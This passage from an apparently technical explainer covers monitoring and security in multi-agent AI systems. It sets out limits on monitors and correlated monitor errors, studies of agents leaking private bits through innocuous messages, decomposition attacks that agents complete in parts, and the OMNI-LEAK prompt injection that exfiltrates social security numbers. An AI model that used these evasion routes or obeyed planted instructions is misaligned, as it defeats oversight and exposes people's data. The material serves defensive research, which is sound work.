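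A model can also share its cache. As it reads, it stores two vectors for every token at every layer, called a key and a value, so that it doesn't have to process the same text again. If B's model had read the invoice and its attachments, B could send this cache to C. C's model could then continue as if it had read them itself, which would save C the work of reading but would make the message much larger. For a model with $\ell$ layers, $d$ numbers in each key or value, and $b$ bytes per number, the cache takes up

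$$2\,\ell\,d\,b$$

bytes per token. With 32 layers, 1,024 numbers and 2 bytes per number, that comes to 131,072 bytes. The 20,000-token bundle from the earlier example would need about 2.6 gigabytes, compared with roughly 80 kilobytes as text.

Vectors from one model are generally meaningless to another, so agents that exchange them need to run the same model or use a trained converter. This makes exchanging vectors easier within one company's system than between companies. OpenAI's multi-agent feature would meet the requirement because all the agents in a request share one model.

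Some Hacker News users expect agents to move toward sending each other internal states because text is a slow and narrow way to pass on what a model has computed. Others object that this would make it harder for people to see what a model is doing or whether it is trying to deceive them. With end-to-end encryption, C's operator can at least read the invoice after C decrypts it, but if the message consists of internal states, the operator would see only numbers even after decryption.

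How much an investigator could recover depends on where the hidden states came from. If B's cache came from reading the invoice, the investigator could probably recover the words. In the usual design, the first layer's cache entry for a token depends only on the token and its position, so someone with a copy of the model can compare that entry with the entries for every possible token. But a model can also produce hidden states without writing words. An investigator could ask a model to describe those states, but would have no original text to check the description against.

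## How much a monitor can detect from what it sees

If the company encrypts the invoice so that only C can read it, a monitor between B and C still sees the envelope, which might include the time somebody last changed the file. The envelope helps the monitor only if unsafe tasks tend to have different envelopes from safe ones. The size of that difference limits how well any monitor can tell the two apart.

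### The limit on any monitor

A monitor's detection rate is the share of unsafe tasks it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of safe tasks it flags. A monitor that flags everything has a detection rate of 100%, but its false-alarm rate is also 100%. The gap between the two rates is therefore a better measure of how well a monitor tells safe tasks from unsafe ones than the detection rate alone.

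Everything a monitor can see when it decides is its view. Suppose the only useful part of the view is the time since somebody changed the invoice file, with these invented figures:

| File last changed | Safe tasks | Unsafe tasks | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within the past hour | 5% | 30% | +25 |
| 1 to 24 hours ago | 25% | 40% | +15 |
| More than a day ago | 70% | 30% | −40 |

A monitor that flags every file changed within the past day catches 70% of the unsafe tasks and wrongly flags 30% of the safe ones, a gap of 40 percentage points. No other rule based on the same information gives a larger gap. Flagging only files changed within the past hour gives a gap of 25 points. To catch 90% of the unsafe tasks, the monitor would also have to flag two thirds of the older files, which would raise its false-alarm rate to about 77%.

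The 40 points are the total variation distance between the two columns. To calculate it, take the difference in each row, ignore the signs, add the differences up and halve the total. If $P(v)$ is the share of safe tasks with view $v$, and $Q(v)$ is the share of unsafe tasks with that view, the distance is

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_v |Q(v)-P(v)|.$$

It is 0 if safe and unsafe tasks produce the same views equally often, and 1 if they never produce the same view.

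The proof of the limit is short. Let $f(v)$ be the probability that the monitor flags view $v$, let $D$ be its detection rate and let $F$ be its false-alarm rate. Then

$$D - F = \sum_v f(v)\,[Q(v)-P(v)] \;\le \sum_{v:\,Q(v)>P(v)} [Q(v)-P(v)] = \mathrm{TV}(P,Q).$$

The inequality holds because the monitor does best by always flagging the views that are more common among unsafe tasks than among safe ones, and never flagging the rest. The final step holds because each column adds up to 100%, so the positive and negative differences have totals of equal size, each half the sum of the absolute values of all the differences.

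Real monitors will usually fall short of this limit. Reaching it requires knowing both columns, and a company may have seen very few unsafe tasks. The attacker can also change the second column. Someone who knows that the monitor checks for recent changes can shrink the distance between the columns by altering the invoice two days early.

If the payload is encrypted, a monitor without the key can learn practically nothing from the ciphertext except its length, and invoices vary in length anyway. If the envelopes of safe and unsafe tasks also look the same, the distance is zero and the detection rate equals the false-alarm rate. A monitor that flags 5% of the safe tasks then catches 5% of the unsafe ones, no better than picking tasks at random.

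### Summaries and outside information

A monitor often reads a summary because the full record is too long. The summary cannot improve the best possible monitor, because a monitor with the original could always write the same summary and then make the same decision. This is an example of the data-processing inequality, a result in information theory that processing data cannot add information about where the data came from. In symbols, if $T$ is any way of summarising a view,

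$$\mathrm{TV}(T(P),T(Q)) \le \mathrm{TV}(P,Q).$$

A summary can still help a monitor that makes poor use of the original. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* by having language models look for decisions in software projects that a user should check. Ordinary code grouped related actions in the existing material and linked each group to its source, without using a language model. Across eight models and nine measures, the reorganised version raised the score in 67 of 72 comparisons. The code added no information, so the gains came from making the material easier to use. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, one of the weaker monitors, rose from 0.12 to 0.22 on one measure of how well it found behaviour that the written requirements had left open.

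Anthropic has used summaries to monitor customers whose agents operate computers. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that reduces each interaction, which can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, to a few hundred. A model then summarises these summaries, which can reveal harm visible only across many interactions. Human raters judged 96% of the first-stage summaries accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, to assess harm. The sample mixed real use with deliberate tests by Anthropic's staff, so the figures may not hold for an attacker who tries to make the important detail look trivial. The second-stage summaries cite specific interactions, so a reviewer can go back to the original text.

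A monitor with another source of information can detect more than the messages alone allow. In the invoice chain, the distance could be close to zero for either the invoice or the supplier records alone, but a monitor with both can compare the account numbers. If the numbers differ for every fraudulent invoice, and for 1% of honest ones because the supplier has changed banks, the distance for the combined view is 0.99.

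### When unsafe tasks are rare

A monitor can produce mostly false alarms even when its detection rate is much higher than its false-alarm rate. Suppose a company's agents handle 100,000 tasks, of which 100 are unsafe. A monitor with a detection rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 1% flags 90 unsafe tasks and 999 safe ones, so only about 8% of its flags are correct. If a person spends five minutes on each flag, reviewing them all takes about 91 hours.

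If $\pi$ is the share of tasks that are unsafe, the share of flags that are correct is

$$\frac{\pi D}{\pi D + (1-\pi)F}.$$

The total variation limit does not depend on $\pi$, but the work of reviewing the flags does. For half the flags to be correct in this example, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.09%. Raising the detection rate to 100% would hardly help, because it would add only ten correct flags.

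This problem predates AI agents. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, considered a small computer network that produces a million log records a day, 20 of them from intrusions. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, about 2% would be real. Axelsson expected the person on duty to learn to ignore all the alarms.

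The figures for the network were assumptions, and nobody knows what share of tasks between agents is unsafe. But if the share is small, a company choosing a monitor should care more about lowering the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% than about raising the detection rate from 90% to 95%.

### Several monitors in a chain

A company might put a monitor at each of four hops and stop a task if any of them flags it. Suppose each monitor has the same rates as before, 90% and 1%. If their errors are independent, an unsafe task gets past all four with probability

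$$0.1^4 = 0.0001,$$

or 0.01%. The share of safe tasks that at least one of them flags is

$$1 - 0.99^4 \approx 0.039,$$

or 3.9%. The company has almost eliminated missed attacks, but it has nearly four times as many false alarms.

Now suppose that 8% of unsafe tasks escape all four monitors because of a shared weakness. The monitors might all be versions of the same model and accept the same kind of disguised instruction. Each monitor still misses 10% of unsafe tasks overall, so testing it separately would give the same result as before. The table gives the results for the batch of 100,000 tasks, assuming that false alarms are independent throughout.

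| Arrangement | Unsafe tasks that pass, of 100 | Safe tasks flagged, of 99,900 |
|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 10 | 999 |
| Four monitors, independent errors | 0.01 on average | 3,936 |
| Four monitors, shared weakness | 8 | 3,936 |
| Two monitors that must both flag a task, independent errors | 19 | 10 |

With the shared weakness, the three extra monitors stop two more unsafe tasks but flag almost 3,000 more safe ones. Requiring two monitors to agree, as in the last row, nearly eliminates false alarms but lets almost a fifth of the unsafe tasks pass.

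Four monitors with the same view cannot always make independent errors. Combining their decisions produces another monitor with that view, which has the same limit on the gap between its detection and false alarm rates. If their errors were independent, the gap would be about 96 points. But if the distance between safe and unsafe views is only 0.90, the gap cannot exceed 90 points, however different the models are.

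The case for stacking safeguards often depends on multiplying their failure rates. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) gives an example in which one safety technique fails 1% of the time, while a set of techniques with independent failures fails once in ten billion. Five techniques at 1% each are enough to reach that rate, but the calculation depends on their failures being independent.

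Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested the assumption that errors are independent on checks that decide whether an agent may carry out an action. The test included 560 actions that the checks should have blocked. One check was a list of 174 text patterns, and the others were language models. The pattern list missed 13.4% of the actions and one of the models missed 10.5%. If their errors were independent, 1.4% of the actions would have got past both, and 1.3% did. But when two Claude models each missed 10.5%, 5.2% of the actions got past both, compared with the 1.1% expected from independent errors. Using models from different companies helped little.

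To compare combinations, Yang calculates how many independent checks would produce the same joint result:

$$n = \frac{\ln P_{\text{joint}}}{\ln g},$$

where $P_{\text{joint}}$ is the share that all the checks miss and $g$ is the geometric mean of their individual miss rates. When a referral to a human counted as a miss, any two models were worth 1.2 to 1.4 independent checks, while the pattern list and one model were worth 1.9 to 2.1. By the same formula, the four monitors with the shared weakness in the table are worth about 1.1.

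Testing each check separately can mislead a buyer. Yang added a set of rules for cloud computing to the pattern list, which cut the list's own misses by 20%, but the new rules caught nothing that any group of three models had missed. The original list was more useful in combination with the models. The four models together missed 19 of the 560 actions, and adding the list reduced this to two.

This does not mean that a pattern list is enough. On a separate set of actions, mostly in cloud administration, the list missed 53% of those it should have blocked because it was not written to cover them. The test also included no attempts to evade the checks, and an attacker who knows the patterns can avoid them. Yang found no sign that the list's failures and the models' failures are related, but had too little data to establish that they are independent.

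Panels of models that vote have a similar problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to decide how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one contradicts the other. On the main set of 1,000 pairs, all nine were wrong on 51, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. Kohli estimates the number of independent votes in a panel of $k$ models as

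$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi},$$

where $\bar\phi$ is the average correlation between the errors of two models. It was 0.391, which makes nine models worth 2.18 votes. As $k$ grows, the result approaches $1/\bar\phi$, or about 2.6, so even a hundred similar models would be worth fewer than three. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) derives the same kind of ceiling for models whose errors are all equally correlated.

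The panel in Kohli's test included models as old as GPT-4o, and the test used questions whose right answers people often disagree about. The errors of current models looking for fraud could be more or less correlated. But correlated errors also appear in software, where right and wrong are clearer. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) reviews experiments in which several people or AI models wrote programs to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. In one experiment with twelve models, combining five programs by majority vote improved reliability by less than half as much as expected.

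It is not clear why the errors coincide. Some tasks are hard, so good monitors of any kind may fail on them. Difficulty accounted for 32% to 62% of the excess joint failures between models in Yang's study, depending on how difficulty was measured and misses were counted. In Kohli's test, difficulty explained only about 7% of the panel's shortfall against independent voting, or 13.5% with a finer measure. The two studies measured different quantities, so their results don't contradict each other, but neither establishes how much of the overlap in errors comes from training models in similar ways.

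In the invoice chain, a second monitor is likely to help most if it works differently from the first or has different information. A persuasive line in the invoice could fool four language models that all read it without the supplier records, but not a program that only compares account numbers.

### What an audit can show about private data

A company may also want to check that its agents don't leak private data to other agents. Suppose agent A runs on a user's device, where it can read emails and health records, and sends routine jobs to an agent in the cloud. If someone has tampered with A, its messages could reveal a private fact without stating it.

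Pandey, Duttagupta and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Judge an Agent by Its Messages*, asked how much an auditor could establish by watching such messages without changing them. They assumed an unusually well-informed auditor. It knows exactly how often an honest agent would send each possible message, how often each kind of private record occurs, and how the receiving agent responds. It may also know which attacks to suspect. But it doesn't know which private record A saw when it sent a particular message.

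The auditor knows all the records and all the messages but not which record belongs with which message, as if someone had shuffled two columns of a spreadsheet separately. How much the messages reveal depends on that pairing, so an agent that leaks data and an honest one can produce the same messages equally often. The distance between the auditor's views of the two agents is then zero, and no test on those messages can tell them apart better than chance.

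Pandey and colleagues measure leakage in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds. They divide the private record into $R$, the part the task needs, and $N$, everything else. Even if the auditor confirms that the messages are exactly right for every value of $R$, the total leakage can lie anywhere in the range

$$[\,I_R,\; I_R + C_R\,].$$

Here $I_R$ is the amount of information the messages reveal about $R$, and $C_R$ is the largest additional amount they could reveal about $N$. In one example, an agent sends each incident report to one of 16 equally likely destinations. An honest agent's messages reveal four bits, which identify the destination, while a leaking agent's messages reveal five because they also disclose a private yes-or-no fact. Both agents send every report to the right place, and the auditor can't tell them apart.

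The auditor can certify the exact leakage only if $C_R = 0$. This happens if and only if, for every possible value of $R$, either $N$ has only one possible value, so there is nothing else to leak, or the task allows the honest agent only one possible message. Free text rarely meets this condition, because an agent can usually phrase the same request in many ways.

Pandey and colleagues then built leaking senders with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, and an invented task of sorting incident reports. With the first sender, a receiver given the method recovered a private bit in all 8,192 test rounds. That sender still chose the right destination in 98.60% of rounds, compared with 98.90% for the honest version. A second sender, which imitated the honest distribution of messages much more closely, leaked the bit in 97.72% of rounds.

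Each score in the table is the probability that a monitor ranks a randomly chosen leaking message, or set of messages, as more suspicious than an honest one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Monitor | Messages per judgement | First sender | Second sender |
|---|---|---|---|
| General checks of the text | 1 | 0.490 to 0.504 | 0.490 to 0.503 |
| Knows the first sender's method | 1 | 0.645 | 0.504 |
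| Knows the first sender's method | 16 | 0.972 | 0.540 |
| Knows the code and the true private bit | 16 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

For the first sender, the total variation distance between single leaking and honest messages was about 0.189, so no monitor that sees one message at a time can score above 0.671. The informed monitor scored 0.645, close to that limit. It did much better with sets of 16 messages, but at its chosen threshold it detected only 56% of the leaking sets, with a false-alarm rate of 1.6%.

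Some of this detection was possible because the honest sender did not always follow its instructions. It was told not to disclose administrative details, but 18.8% of its messages contained at least one. Pandey and colleagues prove that, in a balanced case, the first type of leak becomes harder to detect as honest messages depend less on the private data. A company that trains its agents to be more discreet could therefore make a tampered agent harder to notice.

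Only the monitor that knew the private bit could reliably detect the second sender. To know that bit, an auditor would need access to the data the company wants to protect. Even with that access, detection would fail if the sender and receiver shared a secret key.

The experiment used 64 synthetic records, one small model and a sender whose software the attacker controlled. It shows that such leaks are possible, but not how common they are or how well a larger model would do on a real task. But the proofs do not depend on the model. Better monitoring software cannot remove the limits if the auditor still does not know which message goes with which record.

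### A restricted message format

Pandey and colleagues propose limiting what the sender can transmit, so that the auditor has less to detect. In their test, a trusted program read each message and forwarded only the destination, in a fixed form. If the message contained no valid destination, the program sent a single standard rejection. The receiver could therefore get only 17 different messages, but it made the same decisions as before because it had only ever used the destination.

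A format with 17 possible messages could still carry about four bits if the sender were free to choose among them. But the sender has to choose the right destination to do its job, and a correct destination reveals nothing about the rest of the record. Only mistakes can carry anything more. If $\varepsilon$ is the share of messages with the wrong destination, and the private bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 for every destination, the leak beyond the task itself is at most

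$$2\varepsilon$$

bits per message. The first sender made mistakes in 115 of 8,192 rounds, or 1.40%, which gives a limit of 0.028 bits. No receiver could guess the private bit correctly more than 51.4% of the time in the test, and the receiver that had previously recovered it every time fell to 49.95%.

This limit holds for every sender, even one that shares a key with the receiver. A sender could leak more only by making more mistakes, which the company could notice by checking the results. But the limit applies to each message separately, so small leaks about the same fact could add up over many messages. The program that enforces the format also has to read the message and be outside the sender's control. It could read the message on the sender's side before encryption, so a relay further along still couldn't read it.

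The method's main drawback is inflexibility. An agent that needs an explanation, a contract or a piece of code can't work with 17 fixed messages. The method suits payments better. A could send C only a supplier number, an invoice number and an amount, and C could look up the bank account in the company's records if it had access to them. The message would then have no field for a false account number from the invoice, but a supplier that changed banks would have to update its record some other way.

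## When the harm is spread over several messages

A set of messages can break a rule even if each message is acceptable. Suppose a company lets many employees see the staff directory and lets its planners see salaries by staff number, but lets only the personnel department see who earns what. An orchestrator asks one subagent for staff numbers and names, to print door badges, and another for staff numbers and salaries, to plan a budget. The rules allow both requests, and both subagents comply. The orchestrator now holds two lists that together give every employee's salary by name.

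When somebody divides a harmful task on purpose, researchers call it a decomposition attack. An orchestrator that tells each subagent only what it needs to know can do the same by accident, because it divides every task this way.

| Monitor | Has in view | Can it notice the breach? |
|---|---|---|
| On the hop to the first subagent | the request for names | no |
| With the first subagent's whole history | everything that subagent received and sent | no, unless the same subagent also handled the salaries |
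| With the orchestrator's history | both requests and both replies | yes |
| With the messages of all agents | both requests and both replies, among thousands of others | yes, if it can tell that the two belong together |

A better model would not help the first two monitors. If each honest task asks for one of the two lists, with either equally likely, and each harmful task asks for both, the total variation distance between honest and harmful tasks is 0 for a single message and 1 for the whole task.

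### What agents do with the parts

In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026) measured how often agents carry out harmful tasks that have been split into subtasks. Their benchmark, DecompBench, has 253 tasks in a simulated workplace with a database, file storage, a chat system and a site for sharing code. The tasks include tampering with audit records, financial crime and data theft. A language model split each task into three to nine subtasks, with an average of six.

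To check that the parts looked harmless, the researchers gave each one, without the full task or the other parts, to three guard models trained to label text as safe or unsafe. The guards labelled 96.5% to 97.3% of the parts harmless, and a human check of 150 parts agreed with each guard at least 94% of the time. This also indicates that a guard on a single hop would catch little, since these guards flagged only about 3% of the parts. Without their false-alarm rate on ordinary office requests, we can't tell whether that is better than chance.

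Seven agents then received each task whole and, separately, in parts. The researchers cleared the conversation after each part, so an agent working on the fourth part had no memory of the first three, but it could see their effects on files and databases.

| | Six agents, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|
| Refused the whole task | 88.3% to 96.4% | 23.8% |
| Refused at least one part | 5.5% to 16.6% | 1.8% |
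| Completed the whole task | at most 2.8% | 15.7% |
| Completed the task in parts | 42.7% to 68.3% | 32.0% |

When a divided task failed, it was usually because the agent could not do the work. Refusals accounted for 2.8% to 32.1% of these failures, depending on the agent. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 completed fewer divided tasks than the smaller GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. Kothamasu and colleagues attribute this to overthinking. Such failures provide only weak protection, which may not last.

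The larger models ran each task only once, and GPT-4o judged about a quarter of the success conditions. Neither limitation is likely to explain gaps this large. But the test had no monitor that could see all the parts, so it can't show how much such a monitor would help.

### When a flag comes too early

A monitor that looks across several messages has to decide when it has seen enough. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) proposes scoring monitors on this decision as well as on whether they detect the harm. Its benchmark has about 6,200 transcripts of interactions between a user, an agent and its tools, covering divided tasks and prompt injections.

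Each harmful transcript has a labeled "harm window". It starts at the evidence onset, the first message in which the agent commits to doing anything harmful, and ends when the agent takes the action that accomplishes the overall goal. In one transcript of 72 messages, numbered from 0, the agent commits to sending a deceptive email at message 25 and mails stolen passwords to the attacker at message 68. A monitor gets credit only if its first flag falls between those two points.

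A monitor can fail by raising a flag too late, when nobody can take back the passwords, or too early, before the evidence exists. The transcript opens with a request to look up a company's employee website, as many honest tasks do. At that point there would be no grounds for stopping the work, whether a reviewer or an automatic monitor did it.

The table gives results for monitors built on one model, Gemma 4 26B, with false alarms on at most 10% of harmless transcripts.

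| What the monitor does | Divided tasks detected | First flag inside the window | Injections detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the current message and judges the agent's action | 78.4% | 33.4% | 81.5% |
| Reads the whole conversation and judges what the tasks add up to | 95.6% | 16.6% | no setting met the limit |
| Reads the whole conversation and judges the agent's latest action | 94.3% | 43.3% | 99.7% |
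| Picks out relevant passages, then judges those | 93.2% | 49.5% | 99.5% |

Memory raised the detection rate for divided tasks by at least about 15 points. The gap between the first two columns comes almost entirely from early flags. The monitor in the second row looks worse than it is because it often flagged the user's request just before the agent's first harmful commitment. But it failed on injections, where the harmful text comes from a tool and the user's requests are innocent. Judging the agent's actions worked for both kinds of attack.

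These figures are probably optimistic, because Pramod and colleagues chose the settings for the window scores on the test data. When they fixed the settings beforehand, the scores for divided tasks fell by about 12 points on average. A language model marked the evidence onset, and in a check of 40 transcripts a second model chose exactly the same message only 67.5% of the time, so a near miss may not be meaningful.

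A 10% false-alarm rate would also be far too high in practice. In the earlier batch of 100,000 tasks, the monitor in the third row would raise about 94 correct flags and 9,990 false ones.

Treating an early flag as a complete failure is strict, since it does prevent the harm. Shen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *One Turn Too Late*, use a graded penalty instead. They look for the first turn, $t^*$, at which the conversation would contain enough information for somebody to carry out the harm. If the monitor blocks at an earlier turn $\eta$, one version of their score applies the share

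$$1-\frac{\eta}{t^*}$$

of the full penalty for blocking early. Blocking at turn 4 when the danger point is turn 8 incurs half the penalty, and blocking at turn 7 incurs an eighth. A company that fears irreversible damage could make this penalty small compared with the penalty for a miss.

Their monitor, TurnGate, reads the agent's reply before the user receives it, because whether any harm occurs can depend on the reply. In the salary example, the second subagent might answer with department averages, which would not let the orchestrator work out what anyone earns. A monitor that reads only requests could not distinguish this case from the harmful one. Shen and colleagues report that TurnGate balances safety against needless refusals better than monitors that cannot see replies.

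### What memory costs

A monitor that rereads the whole conversation at every message reads much more than one that looks at each message once. For $N$ messages of $\ell$ tokens each, the totals are

$$N\ell \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{N(N+1)}{2}\,\ell.$$

For 72 messages with an assumed length of 200 tokens each, a monitor that reads each message once processes 14,400 tokens, while one that rereads the whole conversation after every message processes 525,600. Checking only the agent's messages reduces the larger figure, and using a smaller model makes each token cheaper to process. In the tests by Pramod and colleagues, even a model with 2 billion parameters distinguished harmful from harmless divided tasks well when it read the whole conversation, but small models did noticeably worse than large ones on injections.

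A monitor watching thousands of agents at once cannot reread everything, so it needs a low-compute way to find the few earlier messages relevant to the current one.

### Monitors that see many agents

*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a multi-stage monitor of this kind, built for a company that serves many customers.

1. An ordinary monitor gives each request a score for suspiciousness.
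2. A second program turns the request into a vector and places it in a group with similar earlier requests, whichever account they came from.
3. If the request looks suspicious, or its group has collected enough moderately suspicious requests, a language model reads the most suspicious ones together.
4. That model decides whether to allow the current request.

Most requests go no further than the second stage, so about 99% of traffic has almost no added delay.

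The researchers tested it on security exercises that an orchestrator had divided among subagents. An ordinary monitor caught these about a fifth as often as it caught earlier attacks that kept the work together. In the main test, the researchers mixed the attacks into harmless traffic and counted an attack as caught if any one of its requests was refused.

| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | False-alarm rate |
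|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | ordinary | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | joint | 81.1% to 87.2% | 2.35% to 3.09% |
| 100 | ordinary | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | joint | 65.8% | 1.47% |

The joint view helps, but about a third of the attacks still escaped detection in the larger test, and real traffic would contain far more harmless conversations. Both monitors ran on GPT-4.1-mini, a small, old model, so a current one might catch more. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues say that their method does not solve the problem.

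*TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the monitor has no reliable account information. One model is trained to give similar vectors to requests that serve the same harmful goal, even when they are worded very differently. A second model recognises repeats of earlier requests, which then receive the same decision as before. The system caught more than 76% of divided tasks with a false-alarm rate below 0.2%. In one test, it first intervened at about the third request on average, after the attacker had received one or two answers.

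These results depend on what the harmless traffic looks like. In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made the test harder by including 11,393 harmless requests for exactly what the attacks needed. The monitors were allowed to block at most 1% of these and at most 0.5% of unrelated requests. None of the ten methods tested stopped the attacks within those limits. On kinds of task new to the monitors, at least 99% of the attacks succeeded at the first attempt.

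The reason is easy to see in the salary example. In one case, the orchestrator asks for both lists and joins them. In another, the reception desk asks for the names and the finance team asks for the salaries, and neither ever sees the other's list. If the monitor can't tell who sent what, the two cases look identical to it. Sun, Zhao and colleagues prove that no analysis of the requests can then show whether anyone will combine the answers. A monitor can still block requests at random, but this achieves little. Their 91 tasks need about four parts each, and if a monitor blocks 1% of parts independently, a four-part task gets through with probability

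$$0.99^4 \approx 0.96.$$

### Task identifiers and shared memory

The monitor doesn't know which messages belong to the same task. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025), an early proposal for monitors with memory, assumed that the defender could follow each user under a stable account. A public service can't count on this, because one person may hold many accounts. But a company that runs its own agents can give every task an identifier at the first hop and require each later message to carry it.

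The identifier could go in A2A's field for a group of related tasks, if every agent copied it into the work it delegates. It would be safer for the program that delivers the messages to attach the identifier, because an agent that an attacker controls could leave it out or use a false one. Signed records of each hop could later confirm which messages belonged together.

Pramod and colleagues point out that the orchestrator is a natural place to watch, because its history contains every request it sends to a subagent. A hop-by-hop chain has no orchestrator, so the monitor has to assemble the history from several places. If another firm runs some of the agents, the monitor sees only the messages that cross into the company's own part of the chain.

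The monitor also needs to keep a record across hops and check it before the next action. *Innocent Panels, Hateful Stories* (2026), which studies hateful picture stories made one image at a time, finds that only a provider with access to the full session can step in while the user is still making the story. A platform that receives the finished story can only detect it afterwards.

Deciding how much to remember is harder. A memory that covers one task misses a salary list that somebody requests under a new identifier next month. Extending the memory to everything an employee's agents have ever requested will eventually produce false alarms, because it will contain many pairs of lists that nobody meant to combine.

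Shared identifiers and memory remove some of the separation that made the chain attractive. Every agent has to support the same identifier, so a change to its format affects all of them, as a change to the storage format did in Parnas's first design. The memory also brings together content that the company had deliberately kept apart. In the salary example, a monitor that stores both replies holds the combination that the rule forbids, and an intruder could get it by breaking into the monitor alone.

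Under this arrangement, relays can pass messages on without reading them, because the identifier goes in the envelope. But someone has to give the monitor the content, or enough information about it to apply the rule. For the salary rule, the monitor would need only the task identifier and the column headings of each list, so it wouldn't have to store the names and amounts. This works for combinations the company has prohibited. To recognise a harmful combination that nobody listed in advance, the monitor would probably have to read the messages themselves.

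## Tracking untrusted and private content with labels

Agents that work together usually treat one another's messages as legitimate requests, so an attacker who gets an instruction into the data that one agent reads can influence other agents that never see that data. Private information can then leak through any agent that can send messages. One defence is to label each piece of data with where it came from or who may receive it, and to keep the label attached as the data passes between agents.

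### A leak through three agents

*OMNI-LEAK* (Naik, Culligan and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of attack on a small office system. An orchestrator takes questions from staff, a database agent looks up the answers, and a notification agent sends emails. The database has a public table and a private one containing social security numbers. The database agent can open the private table only if the person asking has permission, so an attacker without permission can't get the private data by asking for it. Instead, the attacker plants an instruction in a text field of the public table and waits for the database agent to read it.

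1. An employee with access to the private table asks a harmless question, such as which department a colleague works in.
2. The database agent reads the planted instruction while looking for the answer, and fetches the social security numbers.
3. It returns them to the orchestrator with a request to send them to an outside address.
4. The orchestrator passes the request on, and the notification agent emails the numbers to the attacker.

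The access controls don't help, because the agents work for someone who is allowed to see the data. Naik and colleagues tested ten planted instructions on five models, running each model 3,000 times. The table shows roughly how often a question led to a leak across databases of three sizes.

| Model | Attacker knows how the database is organised | Attacker does not know |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 1 in 4 to 1 in 6 | 1 in 7 to 1 in 9 |
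| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 in 9 to 1 in 17 | 1 in 14 to 1 in 20 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1 in 17 to 1 in 23 | 1 in 34 to 1 in 56 |
| o4-mini | at most 1 in 500 | none |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | none | none |

These are 2025 models, and newer ones probably resist better. But even a low rate matters in a system that many people use. If 100 employees each ask one question a day, and every question brings up the planted text, a rate of 1 in 500 gives a 63% chance of at least one leak within five days.

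Claude Sonnet 4 often recognised the planted text as suspicious, but it sometimes leaked private data when the instruction was to copy the data into the public table instead of emailing it. When Claude Sonnet 4 was the orchestrator and GPT-4.1-mini ran the other agents, the system also leaked data in between 1 in 16 and 1 in 6 questions. The weaker database agent had paraphrased the instruction in a way that hid its purpose, so the orchestrator saw nothing suspicious.

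### Labels for trust and for secrecy

Information-flow control, a method from computer security, tracks untrusted and private data with labels instead of relying on a model to recognise an attack. A trust label marks data as trusted, or as untrusted if an attacker could have written it. A secrecy label lists who may read the data.

The rule for combining labels goes back to Denning's 1976 lattice model of secure information flow, which Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, count among the foundations of research on tracing what agents do. A lattice is an ordering in which any two labels have a least strict label that is at least as strict as both. This is their join, written $\sqcup$. If an agent makes $z$ out of $x$ and $y$, the label of $z$ is

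$$\ell_z = \ell_x \sqcup \ell_y.$$

Anything made partly from untrusted data is untrusted. For secrecy, only those who may read both $x$ and $y$ may read $z$. Suppose the invoice is untrusted and its readers are the finance staff and agent C, while the supplier records are trusted and their readers are the finance staff and the auditors. A report that compares the two is untrusted, and only the finance staff may read it.

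Before an agent acts, an ordinary program checks the labels. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe two basic checks:

- A consequential action, such as a payment, may go ahead only if the decision to take it rests on trusted data.
- Data may leave only if every recipient is an authorised reader. If $R$ is the set of recipients and $S$ the set of readers, then $R \subseteq S$ must hold.

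Either check would stop the leak in OMNI-LEAK if the labels were right, because the request to send the email came from untrusted text and the attacker was not authorised to read the social security numbers. But the attacker planted the instruction in a company database, which Costa and colleagues use as an example of a trusted source. If the database were labelled as trusted, the trust check would let the email through and only the reader check would stop it.

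### The labelled invoice

In the invoice chain, the labels would work like this:

1. A sends B the user's request and the file name. Both are trusted.
2. B's program fetches the invoice from the shared folder. Outsiders can put files there, so the program labels the invoice untrusted and lists the finance staff and C as its readers.
3. The program sees that C is on the list and forwards the file with its label.
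4. C's model reads the invoice. Everything the model writes from then on is untrusted, including the payment order.
5. A program in front of C's payment tool sees the untrusted order, blocks it and asks a person.

B enforces the reader rule without opening the file. If someone tried to send the invoice to an agent outside the list, B's program would refuse. This would work even if the company had encrypted the file for C, because the label could go in the envelope.

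The trust check stops the fraud at the last step, but it also stops every honest invoice from the same folder, because a label records where data came from and not whether it is true. C could pay honest invoices without asking someone each time only if it decided on the payment before reading anything untrusted.

### FIDES

Costa and colleagues built FIDES, an agent that can track untrusted and private content with labels. It hides untrusted data from the planner, the model that chooses the next action.

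1. When a tool returns data, a program compares the label of each field with the label of what the planner has seen so far.
2. If the field has a stricter label, the program stores it in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name.
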